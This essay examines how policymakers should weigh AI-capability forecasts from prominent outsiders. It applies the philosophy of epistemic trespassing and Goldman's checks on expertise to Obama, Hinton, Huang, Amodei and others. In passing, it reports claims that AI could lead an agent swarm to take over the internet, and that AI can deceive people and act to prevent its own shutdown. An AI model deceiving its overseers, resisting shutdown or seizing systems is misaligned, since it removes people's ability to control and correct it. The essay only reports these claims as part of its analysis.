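# How policymakers should weigh prominent outsiders' claims about where AI capabilities are heading

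## Who the prominent outsiders are and what policymakers must decide

Governments making artificial intelligence (AI) policy have to plan for systems that nobody has built yet. A legislature that funds safety research, or decides whether companies need permission to release a powerful model, is acting on a prediction about what AI will be able to do and by when. The way AI's abilities change over time is called the *capability trajectory*. Officials hear about it from engineers and forecasters, but also from people who are famous for something else, such as former presidents, actors, a pope, and scientists speaking far outside the work they are known for.

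Barack Obama is a recent example. He said in a talk at Colgate University that AI is not overhyped, according to InternetUA's *Компанії самі це не вирішать* (21 September 2026), a Ukrainian news report. He acknowledged that people may exaggerate the commercial benefits, but said the technology is starting to improve exponentially. He also said it is entering a phase of recursive self-improvement, in which models take over a fast-growing share of their own training from people.

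A legislator who reads this could do nothing, ask her staff whether anyone has measured such a thing, call a hearing, fund testing in a spending bill, or draft a law limiting how far companies may let AI run their research. Obama plainly wants some action. Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026) reports that earlier that month he had called AI potentially "dangerous" and urged his party to frame policies for it. But he runs no AI laboratory and made his career in law and politics. How much should it affect her choice that Obama was the one who said it?

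### Specialists, outsiders and deference

A *specialist* has both the evidence and the skills to answer the particular question at hand, whatever their job title. An *outsider* lacks the evidence or the skills for that question, however expert they are in something else. The same person can therefore be a specialist on one question and an outsider on the next. A brilliant machine-learning professor who has never seen a company's unreleased models is an outsider on what those models can do, because she is guessing. So is a company lawyer who has the test results but can't understand them.

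*Prominence* is the fame, rank, wealth or prizes that win a speaker attention regardless of how well supported the claim is. *Deference* means giving weight to someone's judgment because of who they are, beyond the reasons they give. Everyone defers to people such as doctors and pilots, usually with good results. Deference becomes a problem when it is based on prominence. *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse* (Boyd 2023) gives the example of the film director James Cameron, who offered his *Terminator* films as an early warning about AI. Philosophers call confident judgment outside one's field *epistemic trespassing*.

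Deference is easiest to see when a speaker gives a number without reasons. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has said that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity seems to him a not unreasonable estimate, and that nobody really knows how to make a sound one. An official who copies that 10% into a risk assessment is relying on Hinton's name. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that the figure has no peer-reviewed work or mathematical model behind it and is only a famous scientist's intuition presented as authoritative, according to *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news summary from 凤凰网. His objection is fair, but it applies equally to his own remark that talk of AI reducing jobs is "complete nonsense", which Afifi-Sabet (2026) featured as a quote of the day in *People talk about AI reducing jobs — complete nonsense*.

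### Five kinds of claim

"Where AI is heading" covers several questions, and they need different knowledge. Obama managed to touch all of them in one talk.

| Kind of claim | Obama's version | What a speaker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do now | The technology deserves its reputation | Test results on current models, and how well the tests predict real work |
| How fast it improves | Progress is turning exponential | Comparable measurements over time, and what drives them |
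| When a milestone arrives | Recursive self-improvement is beginning | All of the above, a clear definition of the milestone, and skill in putting probabilities on dates |
| What society will feel | AI can increasingly replace junior lawyers | How firms hire and spend, and which rules and liabilities bind them |
| What should be done | Governments must regulate, because companies will not solve the problem themselves | What each policy costs and achieves, and whose interests should count |

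Obama's claim about self-improvement matters most for policy, but it is also the hardest to check because he gave no threshold or date. Alongside it, InternetUA cited a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that Claude was leading 26% of its research into future generations of AI, up from 1% six months earlier. A legislator can follow up on that figure by asking Anthropic what counts as "leading" and who did the counting.

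Daniel Kokotajlo, whose job at OpenAI included forecasting AI, told a Senate subcommittee that AI already writes almost all the code at the leading companies (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He put the chance that these companies automate the whole research process by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He may be wrong. Specialists do misjudge these things, as the title of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, suggests. But Kokotajlo's claim has a date and a probability, so others can later judge him on it, as they can anyone else who makes forecasts in that form.

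### Sorting recent speakers

In an October 2026 interview, Hinton said that AI first automates digital tasks with clear inputs and outputs, such as beginner programming, data analysis and sorting documents, according to *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a write-up by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Hinton is well placed to judge which tasks a neural network can learn. He also expects companies to increasingly replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, according to Kamatica's *Kum veštačke inteligencije upozorava*, a Serbian report. On that question he is an outsider, because the answer depends on wages, regulation, customers and how managers behave.

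His best-known mistake came from treating the two as one. About ten years ago he advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, contrasts that advice with a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. The comparison is loose because technologists run the scanners and radiologists interpret the images. Huang's explanation, as summarised by 凤凰网, is that reading scans is only one task within the job, and that faster reading let hospitals handle more patients, so they wanted more doctors. This is a sensible hypothesis about labour demand, but Huang, like Hinton, is not a labour economist.

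Company chiefs are a harder case. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents (programs that act on their own) that could take over the entire internet (Winfield, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*). Amodei is about as close as anyone can be to the evidence on what Anthropic's own models do today. But whether a swarm could seize the internet also depends on how well the internet is defended, which network-security engineers know more about. Amodei's warnings also advertise the power of Anthropic's product, though they invite rules that would bind the company. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which AI runs, called predictions of human extinction within a few years irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects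 AI extinction warnings*, 2026). Their financial interests don't make either man an outsider, but they are a good reason to ask for test results instead of relying on interviews.

Economists know more than any of these men about wages and hiring. But an economic forecast about AI depends on assumptions about what the systems will be able to do, and economists are usually outsiders on that question. In 2023 the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to the world economy. The report relied on a "proprietary database" and more than 100 unnamed experts, as Boyd complains. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the figure is economics and how much is a guess about the technology, or which specialist to ask about it.

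Pope Leo XIV hardly made any claim about AI capabilities. On a flight home from France on 28 September 2026, he asked people to take seriously "the concerns raised by many of the experts, specialists in AI" (The Straits Times, *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'*, 2026). His encyclical on AI goes further and calls for strong regulation and a slowdown. A pope can speak with some authority to Catholics about whose interests count, but his office gives him no special knowledge of what a slowdown would achieve.

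The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt shows how quickly a speaker can move between kinds of claim. At a dinner in September 2026, he said of AI companies that "the law should be shutting them down" (Dodds, 2026, *‘The Law Should Be Shutting Them Down’*). That is a view about what should be done, and any citizen may hold one. A month later, he warned of models "being trained to hijack your intimacy" (Ray, 2026, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Sounds the Alarm on AI Models*). That is a factual claim about how companies train their products, which training records and tests could confirm or refute. He now also holds a United Nations-appointed advocacy role, which gives him a larger audience but no additional evidence for his claims (The A.V. Club, 2026, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt, in his new U.N.-appointed role, addresses AI impact*).

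Policymakers should hold sceptics' claims to the same standard. Associated Press' *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) contrasts Obama's appeal with Donald Trump's remark that critics of AI are "bringing up things that won't happen". That remark is a very confident forecast about where AI capabilities are heading.

### What a claim can be to a policymaker

A prominent person's claim is *evidence about AI* only if the person is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Amodei's warning is evidence to the extent that it reflects what Anthropic's staff have seen in their tests. Obama's adds little by itself, unless he has had briefings he did not mention.

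More often, outsiders point to someone else's evidence. The Pope pointed to specialists. US senator Schiff (2026) pointed to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in his newsletter *The Race to Stop an AI From Destroying Mankind*. An unnamed congresswoman in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading companies would have to issue warnings before Congress acted. In these cases, it is useful to examine the underlying evidence and give no extra weight to the outsider's repeating it. If all three have been listening to the same few dozen researchers, an official who treats their statements as three further warnings is counting the same evidence several times.

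A claim can also be a reason to investigate, even for someone who thinks it is probably false. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026 at which Representative Eli Crane asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill anyone in the room, but he still wanted the government to "seriously fund AI safety research" because people need to know much more about how the models work. That makes sense whether or not he and Crane agree on a forecast, because research costs little and the stakes are high if the worry turns out to be right.

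Finally, a claim can be a *political fact about public concern*, or help to create one. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Elected officials owe those voters an answer, but the voters' worry doesn't show when AI will reach a given milestone. Polls that seem to show that well-informed people worry most need careful reading. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults in which 77% of those with high scores for AI knowledge thought the risk of losing control was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 52% of those with low scores. But the pollsters counted saying that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown as knowledge,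 so respondents who believed these alarming claims scored higher partly because they believed them.

Obama's talk is weak evidence about where AI capabilities are heading, but it points officials to Anthropic's 26% figure and gives them a decent reason to ask questions. It also matters politically because many Democrats listen to him. An official who treats that political importance as evidence will overestimate what she has learned about AI.

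### What it means to change a priority

Committee time is scarce. While the April roundtable met, other members of Congress were debating surveillance powers, the war with Iran and funding for the Department of Homeland Security. Lawmakers at the roundtable also wanted to discuss federal workers pasting sensitive data into chatbots, AI-generated pornography of real people, and energy use. Spending more time on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would leave less time for other issues.

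The least demanding response is inquiry. Stan (2026) announced in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Senator Bernie Sanders had convened a private bipartisan briefing for 16 September 2026 with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. The briefing took some of the senators' time and committed them to nothing. According to 虎嗅网, Hinton remarked afterwards that those who came already cared about AI risk and did not represent Congress as a whole. A formal hearing, such as the one at which Kokotajlo testified two weeks after the briefing, takes more preparation and puts claims on the record, where opponents can attack them.

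Policymakers must next decide on staff and funding. A committee that hires people who can interpret a model evaluation pays their salaries every year, but their expertise is useful under almost any forecast, including one that AI will stall. Research grants and testing programmes cost more. Congress can cut them in a later budget, but it can't recover the money already spent, and rebuilding a team that has broken up is slow.

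Binding rules are the strictest option, and proposals for them vary widely. Hinton favours an approval process like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, in which a developer would have to show that a frontier system is safe before releasing it. Sanders's bill would go further, outlawing superintelligence altogether and halting other advanced projects until the country has new safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). In early December 2026 he declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor, though only the president has the power to do so, as Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. But he will try again in January with a Senate majority behind him.

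A statute is hard to undo because repeal needs both chambers and normally the president's signature. By the time a pause is repealed, companies may have dropped projects, lost staff or moved abroad, and patients will have waited longer for any medicines the paused systems would have helped find. Sanders granted that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he "would rather be safe than sorry". His argument has force, because if the fears are sound, the harm from waiting to act cannot be reversed. But it justifies a pause only if the danger is likely enough and near enough to outweigh the harm the pause would do. For that judgment, Sanders says he relies on "some of the leading experts in the world".

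## Philosophical arguments about experts who judge outside their field

Sanders's reliance on leading experts makes sense only where the questions behind his bill fall within their fields. Linus Pauling was a leading expert who went badly wrong outside his. After winning Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for campaigning against atomic weapons, he told the public that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers ran studies, found none of the promised effects and dismissed him as a crackpot. Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. Vitamin manufacturers paid for his campaign and grew rich on the sales.

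In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne opens with Linus Pauling's claims about vitamin C and argues that the fault lay in how Pauling reached his view. Even if vitamin C had turned out to cure colds, Pauling would merely have been lucky. This matters for AI policy because, unlike claims about vitamin C, claims about what AI will do in 2030 can't be tested today. An official who has to judge such a claim now can still check whether the speaker was in a position to know.

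### Why trespassing is a reason for doubt

The argument has five steps.

1. A field is a set of questions. An expert in it has enough relevant evidence to answer them reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence.
2. Some questions are *hybridized*, which means that a reliable answer needs evidence or skills from two or more fields.
3. Someone who is an expert in only one of those fields lacks part of what a reliable answer needs.
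4. Judging the question confidently without that part breaks a rule of good judgment.
5. An expert who recognises that she is in this position therefore has a reason to lower her confidence, unless she has reason to accept a *defence*, meaning some fact that shows she has broken no such rule.

Experts in this sense can still be wrong. Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken. An expert may also know that a question is still open, so a specialist who declines to name a year for some AI milestone may be showing the competence a committee wants.

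Ballantyne's example of a hybridized question is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period. Palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers each know part of the answer. An expert in one field can struggle with such a question because they lack another field's evidence, its skills, or both. Pauling probably lacked some of each. He understood the vitamin C molecule, but judging whether it cures cancer requires evidence from trials in patients and knowledge of how such trials can mislead.

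The fourth step is the easiest to attack. Suppose a mechanic can check an engine for a fault with a five-minute test or with one that takes several hours. If the quick test is fairly reliable and finds nothing, she can skip the slow one and still be judging well. A physicist might likewise treat his own methods as the quick test. Ballantyne replies that anyone who knows a question is hybridized has reason to doubt that one field's tools are enough. But he also calls questions hybridized when experts in different fields could each try to answer them with their own resources, and some of those questions may have a quick test. Someone who knows nothing about neural networks could plot the length of the tasks that AI systems complete each year and extend the line. If forecasts made that way had a good record, making them would require no further expertise. Whether any method has such a record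 is an empirical question.

The conclusion is also weaker than people tend to assume when they accuse someone of trespassing. Learning that a speaker has trespassed tells a listener how he formed his belief, but it is not evidence that the belief is false. Ballantyne leaves open how far confidence should fall. He doesn't object to people investigating questions outside their field, only to their answering them confidently. A physicist who spends a year studying AI progress and publishes a list of open questions has done nothing wrong by this standard.

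Strictly, the argument covers only people who are experts in some field. Ballantyne and Dunning's *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* uses "trespassing" more broadly, for anyone who sets aside the experts' judgment in favour of their own, so an actor or a president can trespass too. But the genuine expert is the harder case for policymakers, because senators are more likely to assume that a Nobel laureate in another science understands AI than that an actor does.

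### Three defences, tried on a physicist and an economist

Suppose a physicist tells a committee that AI will match the best human scientists by 2030, and an economist tells it that nothing like this will happen before 2060. Both have distinguished careers, but neither has worked on AI. Ballantyne considers three defences that such "trespassers" might offer for judging outside their field, and thinks they can seldom rely on any of them.

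A trespasser can say that *the other field has nothing relevant to offer*. Most educated people justify ignoring astrologers this way, since astrologers have skills and lore that others lack but no reliable method. But people dismiss other fields far too easily. Ballantyne has lost count of the philosophers who have told him that a famous problem in his own speciality is a waste of time. The physicist might call machine learning mere tinkering without a theory, and the economist might call the laboratories' results marketing. The economist would have a point about some company announcements, but to tell which ones, she would have to learn how the tests work and how a model can inflate its score. Once she had learned enough to establish the defence, she would no longer need it, because she could judge the results herself.

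The defence that *one's own evidence is conclusive* would succeed if the physicist were ruling something out. If a company promised a computer that broke the laws of thermodynamics, he could refute it without consulting a programmer. Physical limits exclude some forecasts, but they don't show which of the remaining dates is right. The economist might point out that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity. That is good evidence about how quickly firms adopt new tools, but it doesn't show what the tools will be able to do. As a useful check, Ballantyne adds that someone who thinks she has a decisive argument should be able to explain why well-informed people still disagree.

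He expects trespassers' most common defense to be that their skills transfer. A physicist who has spent a lifetime reasoning about complicated systems may feel that AI is just another one. Even if the physicist's skills do transfer, they are only half of what expertise requires, because the physicist would still need the evidence.

Psychologists who study the transfer of learning have found that knowledge can carry over to a task that is almost the same, but often doesn't when the setting changes more. In an experiment first run in 1908 and repeated in 1941, boys shot BB guns at a target under water. The experimenters explained to some of them how water bends light, so that the target isn't where it seems to be. When the depth changed, these boys needed fewer shots than the others to hit the target again. But children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the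 street couldn't solve similar problems on paper in a classroom. In another study, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare because they didn't notice that the two had the same structure.

Skills can also carry over when they shouldn't. Experimenters asked middle-school pupils how old a ship's captain was if the ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats. About three quarters answered with a number. One boy who had added the animals explained that this is what you do in problems like that. Hinton seems to have made the same mistake when he advised people to stop training radiologists.

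Ballantyne cites more studies than the underwater shooting experiment, although the economics writer Noah Smith complains in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* that he offers little evidence beyond it. But many of the studies tested children on small tasks, so it is unclear how much they show about eminent scientists. In the most relevant one, professional historians and high-school seniors reconstructed the Battle of Lexington from fragmentary and conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best, followed by historians of other periods and places, and then the students. The historians working outside their specialty were therefore less skilled than the specialists but still better than novices.

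On that evidence, the physicist and the economist are each worth hearing on part of the question. A language model's prediction error falls along a fairly regular curve as developers use more computation to train it. Physicists are used to such curves, so one who has studied the data may have something useful to say about whether this one will continue. He has much less to say about which abilities appear at which point on it. The economist can fit a trend to test scores, but she may not know that some scores flatten because the test has run out of hard questions, or that others rise because the answers leaked into the training data. Ballantyne stresses this need for background knowledge. Advice such as "consider other explanations" is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the other explanations are.

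He also compares the confident trespasser to a classical pianist who says he can play bebop without having studied it. The sensible reply is to ask the pianist to play some. The equivalent for AI is a record of forecasts for specific dates that have since passed, and neither of these witnesses has one.

### Machine-learning researchers can trespass too

Policymakers have reason to listen to physicists and economists as well as the people who build AI systems, because forecasts about AI draw on several fields. Kokotajlo, for example, gives even odds that AI companies will automate their whole research process by the end of 2028. Machine-learning researchers know most about whether current training methods can produce a system that picks good research problems, but they may not have thought hard about the other questions involved. The date also depends on how many chips manufacturers can make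 and whether anyone can supply the electricity, which are questions for other kinds of engineers. Whether investors will keep paying is a question of economics and finance. Turning these judgments into a probability takes practice in forecasting, including a sense of how often ambitious technical projects run late.

Ballantyne argues that a question can be hybridized even when experts from only one field address it. Whether it is hybridized depends on the evidence and skills that a good answer needs. The question of where AI capabilities are heading therefore doesn't belong to machine learning just because machine-learning researchers are the people who discuss it. It is hybridized in Ballantyne's sense, and a machine-learning researcher who confidently names a year for automated research is open to the same criticism as the physicist.

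Her defences are better than the physicist's, but how much better depends on how far ahead she is forecasting. If she is predicting what her company's next model will do in three months, she can fairly say that other fields offer nothing relevant. The chips are installed and the money is spent, so hardware engineers and economists have little to add. She can't say the same of a ten-year forecast, because chip factories, power supplies and investors' patience could each change the answer. As a rough rule for officials, the further ahead a forecast reaches, the less support a background in machine learning alone gives it.

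An AI expert sometimes also has conclusive evidence. If she has watched a system carry out a research project from start to finish, no argument from economics can show that AI is incapable of it. Outsiders may still be arguing about it because her employer has kept the result secret. But a committee can't tell whether she is bluffing about a secret result, so it should ask to see the demonstration. Even a real demonstration would show only what AI can do now, not when it will gain its next ability.

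A researcher is likely to overestimate how well her skill at predicting experiments carries over to predicting industry progress. Her work gives her constant practice in predicting how the next experiment will turn out, but predicting when a whole industry will reach a milestone is a different task, with slower feedback and many more ways to fail. Researchers' past forecasts can show whether their skill does carry over.

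Policy questions take experts even further outside their fields. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that someone who can reliably assess claims about how viruses evolve will typically lack the competence to judge whether a lockdown's benefits outweigh its costs. A researcher who understands how a model might deceive its operators is in the same position with a national pause on AI development. She can describe the danger the pause is meant to prevent, but she is an outsider on what it would cost hospitals and businesses and whether other countries would use the time to catch up.

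Some trespassers are still better placed to judge than others. The researcher lacks some of the evidence and skills the question requires, while a film director lacks nearly all of them, so the argument does not justify an official in believing whomever she likes on the grounds that everyone is trespassing. It also applies equally to sceptics, because the claim that AI will not automate research by 2028 answers the same hybridized question and requires the same evidence and skills.

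It is also unclear what lowering one's confidence means when the claim is already a probability. Ballantyne's principle concerns people who accept that something is true. A person who is sure that AI will automate research by 2028 can become less sure. Kokotajlo's estimate of 50% already allows for doubt, though someone who thinks such upheavals are rare would still find it bold. The principle doesn't determine whether he should move towards 10%, because big changes usually take longer than their enthusiasts expect, or towards some figure that economists and chip engineers would give. It can probably justify at most a wider range and a plain statement of which inputs he took from other people.

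Experts can avoid this problem by making conditional claims, which Ballantyne treats as part of an expert's own field. An economist can say what would happen to wages if AI could do most office work by 2030, and leave others to judge whether it will. A machine-learning researcher can say what she would expect if computing power kept growing at its present rate. Officials can ask for testimony in this form. McKinsey's estimate would have been easier to judge if it had been stated conditionally.

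Ballantyne also suspects that most important questions can't be answered without trespassing, and concludes that people should not trespass alone. A forecaster who shows her reasoning to a chip engineer and an economist has better grounds for confidence if both say it sounds right. Ballantyne calls this an *easement*, after the legal right to cross someone else's land. He concedes that she may not know enough about chips to tell whether her engineer is typical of the field. *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration* (2023) goes a little further in defence of trespassers, arguing that collaborators who speak about one another's subjects sometimes benefit the joint work, though they can also seriously hamper it.

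Governments have to base their decisions on something. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that the coronavirus changed the duties of experts in other fields, so that conduct that would be irresponsible over vaccination might be obligatory over the new disease. AI policy resembles the early pandemic in at least one respect, since the question is too new for anyone to have a settled body of findings to defer to. That strengthens the case for economists and physicists to join in, but it doesn't make their guesses more accurate.

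### Who owns the question

Fields of expertise overlap, so the boundaries between them are less clear than the word "trespassing" suggests. A blood specialist may reject a cancer specialist's plan for a bone-marrow transplant because she knows that the patient can't absorb enough food to survive it. She is right to contradict him in his own field because they share much of their medical knowledge and she knows more about the patient. On this view, a speaker's authority in another field extends only as far as the overlap. A hospital lawyer who helped write the official criteria for brain death into policy can explain them, but he shouldn't advise on ventilator settings.

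This view is more favorable to experts from nearby fields than Ballantyne's account, and it fits the result with the historians. It also allows finer distinctions among people who speak about AI. Jensen Huang has run a chip company for decades, so his claims about how much computing power the industry can deliver in two years fall within the overlap between his business and AI research, but his dismissal of the risk of human extinction does not.

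Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, grant that trespassers can defend their judgments with their skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have thought. But they think a trespasser also needs a feel for whom to take seriously and when to be cautious in disagreeing, which comes mostly from long experience in a field. This feel seems to be what a clever newcomer to AI is most likely to lack. A physicist can read the published papers in a year, but will find it harder to learn which tests insiders have quietly stopped trusting, or which objections they considered and dropped. In AI forecasting, though, nobody has had very long to acquire this know-how, and the field changes so fast that some of what veterans have learned may be out of date.

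Insiders may also be wrong about whom to take seriously. Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, calls it "epistemic squatting" when a group occupies a subject, certifies its own members as the experts and treats every critic as an intruder. His examples are string theorists, who he says kept promising tests of their theory that never came, and a school of economists whose models bore little resemblance to reality, though some won Nobel Prizes. In both cases, he argues, critics from neighbouring fields did most to expose the problem, and they succeeded only when they took their case to the public.

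Such disputes also arise in government. Canada's task force on preventive health care had kidney specialists chair its breast-screening panel in both 2011 and 2018. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long* presents this as epistemic trespassing and criticizes the teams for including no radiologist, breast surgeon or oncologist. A defender of the task force could reply that weighing clinical trials is a separate skill, and that people who provide screening have a stake in recommending it. Each side can accuse the other of trespassing, and the accusation doesn't settle who is right. Similarly, if AI companies' staff define who counts as an expert on AI's future, they can classify anyone who might check their forecasts as a trespasser.

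Smith also thinks outsiders can bring benefits. He cites a study in which researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear, and each group came up with more novel ideas for the other groups' problem than for its own. Nate Silver moved from baseball statistics to election forecasting and, in Smith's view, forced the established forecasters to improve. The writer Zeynep Tufekci argued for masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic, against the advice of the main health agencies, which later reversed that advice.

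These cases support different lessons for AI. The safety-gear study measured how novel people's ideas were, and novel forecasts aren't especially likely to be right. The study is therefore a better argument for inviting outsiders to suggest safety tests than for asking them when AI will overtake scientists. Silver's case is more relevant because he made forecasts, but elections soon showed how accurate they were. Tufekci's case is the hardest for Ballantyne, since a timid, heavily qualified article might have changed nothing. Smith admits that many cranks were just as bold during the pandemic and did harm. Nobody has counted how many outsiders turn out like Tufekci and how many like Pauling, so neither list of examples shows how outsiders do on average. An official could also have checked Tufekci's argument against the evidence on masks, without deferring to her.

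### Telling listeners where expertise ends

Ballantyne's principle applies to trespassers who recognise what they are doing, and many don't. He expects this, because people who know little about a subject also tend to lack the knowledge that would show them how little they know. Pauling, for example, never seems to have doubted himself. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, therefore looks for a fault that exists whether or not trespassers notice it. On DiPaolo's account, they mistreat their audience by abusing the authority that expertise gives them and neglecting how poorly placed novices are to protect themselves.

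This seems the more useful account for policymakers, who are the novices in question. It also applies to speakers who never claim expertise they lack. *Pseudoexpertise* notes that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson doesn't claim to be an expert in philosophy when he comments on it. But a listener may credit him with expertise anyway, and a committee chair who introduces a witness by listing his prizes encourages the same mistake.

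The philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposes that when an expert speaks outside her field and listeners are likely to take her words as expert testimony, she should say that they are not. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, describes Gerken's two test cases. In one, a local news station interviews a specialist in atmospheric composition about global warming and asks how it will affect marine life. In the other, a psychologist who studies colour vision is testifying in court and begins to discuss the defendant's troubled social background. Gerken would have both say something like "this is outside my expertise, but I think...". One of the 47 climate scientists interviewed for *Advocacy* was troubled by colleagues who move between subjects without declaring where their expertise lies. The interviewees also found it hard to say where one area of expertise ends and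 the next begins, so even a conscientious speaker may not know when to add the warning.

Satta accepts that experts may speak outside their field in a television interview if they give a warning, but he thinks expert witnesses in court should not do so even with one. His main example is Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat in a guard's face in 1988 and was tried for attempted murder. Under Texas law, a conviction required an act that could have killed the guard, and saliva doesn't transmit HIV. The court admitted four witnesses as experts on HIV. A psychologist and an orthopaedic surgeon said that spitting could transmit the virus, and an infectious-disease physician put the chance at low but not zero. The fourth, the only one who directed research on HIV infections, said that nobody had ever shown transmission by saliva. The jury believed the prosecution's witnesses and convicted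 Weeks, and the higher courts upheld the verdict.

Satta doubts that disclaimers work in court, so one from the surgeon might not have saved Weeks. Over a long trial, jurors will more easily remember that someone appeared as an expert than which sentence came with a caveat. And if the judge lets the witness continue, jurors can reasonably infer that the testimony deserves their trust.

A congressional hearing falls between the two settings. Senators may ask a witness anything they like, and a ban on speaking outside one's field would stop a machine-learning researcher from answering questions about jobs or chips, so Gerken's disclosure is the more workable rule. But Satta's worry about memory still applies fully. Hinton gave his 10% figure with the caveat that nobody can make a sound estimate, and Huang's complaint about the figure suggests that it had circulated without the caveat.

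A general disclaimer at the start of a hearing is therefore of little use. A disclaimer has to accompany the claim it qualifies, in both the spoken answer and the written record. Trespassers often don't notice they are trespassing, so the committee can't rely on them to volunteer these disclaimers. For each forecast, members can ask the witness which parts rest on her own work and who would know about the rest.

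## How much an outsider's word should change a policymaker's estimate

Even when a witness says plainly where her expertise ends, a committee must still decide how far to believe her within it, and few members can check her claims themselves. Philosophers call this the *novice/expert problem*. Plato raised it in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that laypeople who rely on experts do so blindly.

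Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. A juror who didn't see a crime can still find out whether each eyewitness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman proposes five comparable checks on people who claim to know something: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track record.

### Goldman's five checks on AI claims

An expert's arguments are of limited help to a policymaker, because many of their premises are what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that a novice can't check them. A senator understands Kokotajlo's statement that AI writes almost all the code at the leading companies, but she can't verify it herself. She can still watch how he responds to criticism. If one witness answers every objection while her opponent leaves many unanswered, Goldman treats that as inconclusive evidence that the first witness knows more.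 He gives little weight to quick, polished answers, because coaching can produce them. Hinton and Huang both get plenty of practice from interviews, so a committee would probably learn more from their written answers to the same questions than from watching them debate.

Other experts' agreement is further evidence only if they reached their views at least partly on their own. Such independence is hard to establish in AI, where researchers move between the same few companies and read the same reports.

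Credentials show that other people in a field once judged someone competent, but they don't show that he is being careful now. *Misplaced trust in expertise* lists Luc Montagnier, who shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, among the apparent authorities who promoted false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. It also describes Percival Lowell, who announced that the straight lines another astronomer had reported on Mars were irrigation ditches dug by intelligent aliens. Trained astronomers of his day knew he had no grounds for this claim. A professorship in machine learning is good evidence that someone understands how models learn, but not that she can predict when AI will reach particular milestones.

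A novice can often easily find out whether an expert has a stake in a claim. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The gap is large, though some of it may reflect which drugs companies choose to study. The difficulty with AI is that nearly everyone who has seen the best evidence works for a company that sells AI products.

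Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can therefore confirm that someone keeps getting such predictions right without learning how she does it, and can then give some trust to the people she trained or vouches for. A forecast about AI can be checked the same way if it names a date and an event that ordinary people could recognise. Obama's remark about recursive self-improvement can't be, so it can't improve or damage his track record.

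### Levy's objection

Neil Levy argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that it takes expertise to judge experts well by their debating, their agreement with colleagues, their credentials or their interests. A well-prepared industry spokesman will usually outperform a real scientist in debate. People who reject a consensus say it came from groupthink, and only someone who knows the field can tell groupthink from healthy reliance on colleagues. Both sides of a lasting dispute can produce impressive credentials, and each can accuse the other of having a stake in the outcome, since even scientists need grants and prestige.

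Track records are hard to judge when people disagree about what happened. Researchers still dispute whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered deaths, even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count. AI experts could likewise disagree in 2029 about whether AI had automated research in 2028.

Levy thinks people use Goldman's checks to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a crank institute will check credentials as carefully as someone who trusts the major universities, but will end up believing the institute's fellows instead of the people the universities appoint.

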